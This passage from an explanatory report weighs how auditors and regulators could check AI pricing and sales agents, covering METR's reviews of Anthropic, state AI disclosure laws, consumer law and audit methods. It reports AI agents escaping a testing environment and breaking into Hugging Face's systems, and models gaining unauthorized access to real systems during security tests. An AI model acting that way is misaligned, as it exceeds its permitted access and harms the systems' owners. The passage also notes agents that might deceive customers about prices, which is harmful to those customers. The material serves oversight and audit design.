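METR had much more access for its next review, including to extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but this time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. In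 a related METR report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so readers can't check them.

Goyal and colleagues describe stricter terms at OpenAI, whose agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. An auditor working under such terms could not do a matched run on a sales agent, because that requires running the agent again.

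Preparing material for outside reviewers can reveal gaps in a company's own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Only while gathering material for METR did Anthropic notice that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A company that can overlook some of its own test records could also unintentionally supply an incomplete list of private inputs.

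### What the law requires

Three US states have passed laws on what large AI developers must disclose, but these laws address safety, not what agents gain from customers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Even the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting, so an agent that merely overcharged people would not either.

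New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

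All three laws apply to companies that develop the most advanced models. A shop that runs its sales agent on someone else's model would not have to publish or audit anything under them.

General consumer law is more relevant because it applies to sellers whatever software they use. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. UK law bans misleading statements and omissions, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine firms that break these rules. EU law requires traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalize a price. Like New York's notice about personal data, the EU notice does not have to state whether the customer is paying more as a result.

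These rules mostly concern what a seller says or leaves out, not its share of the surplus. An agent that lied about its price limit might break them, but one that charged $1.95 for the rice without saying anything false probably would not. A regulator enforcing them would therefore need the agent's messages more than a calculation of its gains, though the calculation could help show how much customers had lost.

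### How much access to give

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary access to a model to copy its abilities, extract training data or find ways around its safeguards. A pricing audit would add risks because the private inputs are often personal data about customers, who may not want a regulator to read their browsing history. Costs are also sensitive, because sellers who learned each other's costs from a leak might find it easier to keep prices high.

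Deep access is also expensive and tends to come with conditions. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of evaluators who work inside companies with a larger group of outside auditors who see less but are more independent. A firm that can veto a report or choose the questions may get a more favorable audit even if it shares a lot of data.

Limited access can make a firm look better than it is, as the difference between the public and internal versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report suggests. An auditor who sees only selected records also cannot tell whether the firm has left something out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes one arrangement that helps, in which Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and METR's published review covered the redactions made for the public version.

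Cryptography can reduce the conflict. With private information retrieval, the auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary test. Fetching an answer took less than four seconds, even from an eight-gigabyte database. Stronger methods would let the auditor send encrypted questions directly to the model, without agreeing on a pool of cases in advance, but Godinot and colleagues consider these methods too slow and restrictive for now.

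An auditor may be able to measure an information advantage without access to a model's hidden layers, mainly by rerunning the pricing system with and without particular inputs. It could do this on the firm's own computers so that customer records stay with the firm. To check that the firm has supplied the right version of the system, the auditor could rerun transactions for which it secretly holds receipts and see whether the prices match. If the system is a language-model agent that bargains differently each time, the auditor would have to rerun each negotiation many times and check whether the price on the receipt falls within the usual range. This test could miss a small change to the agent.
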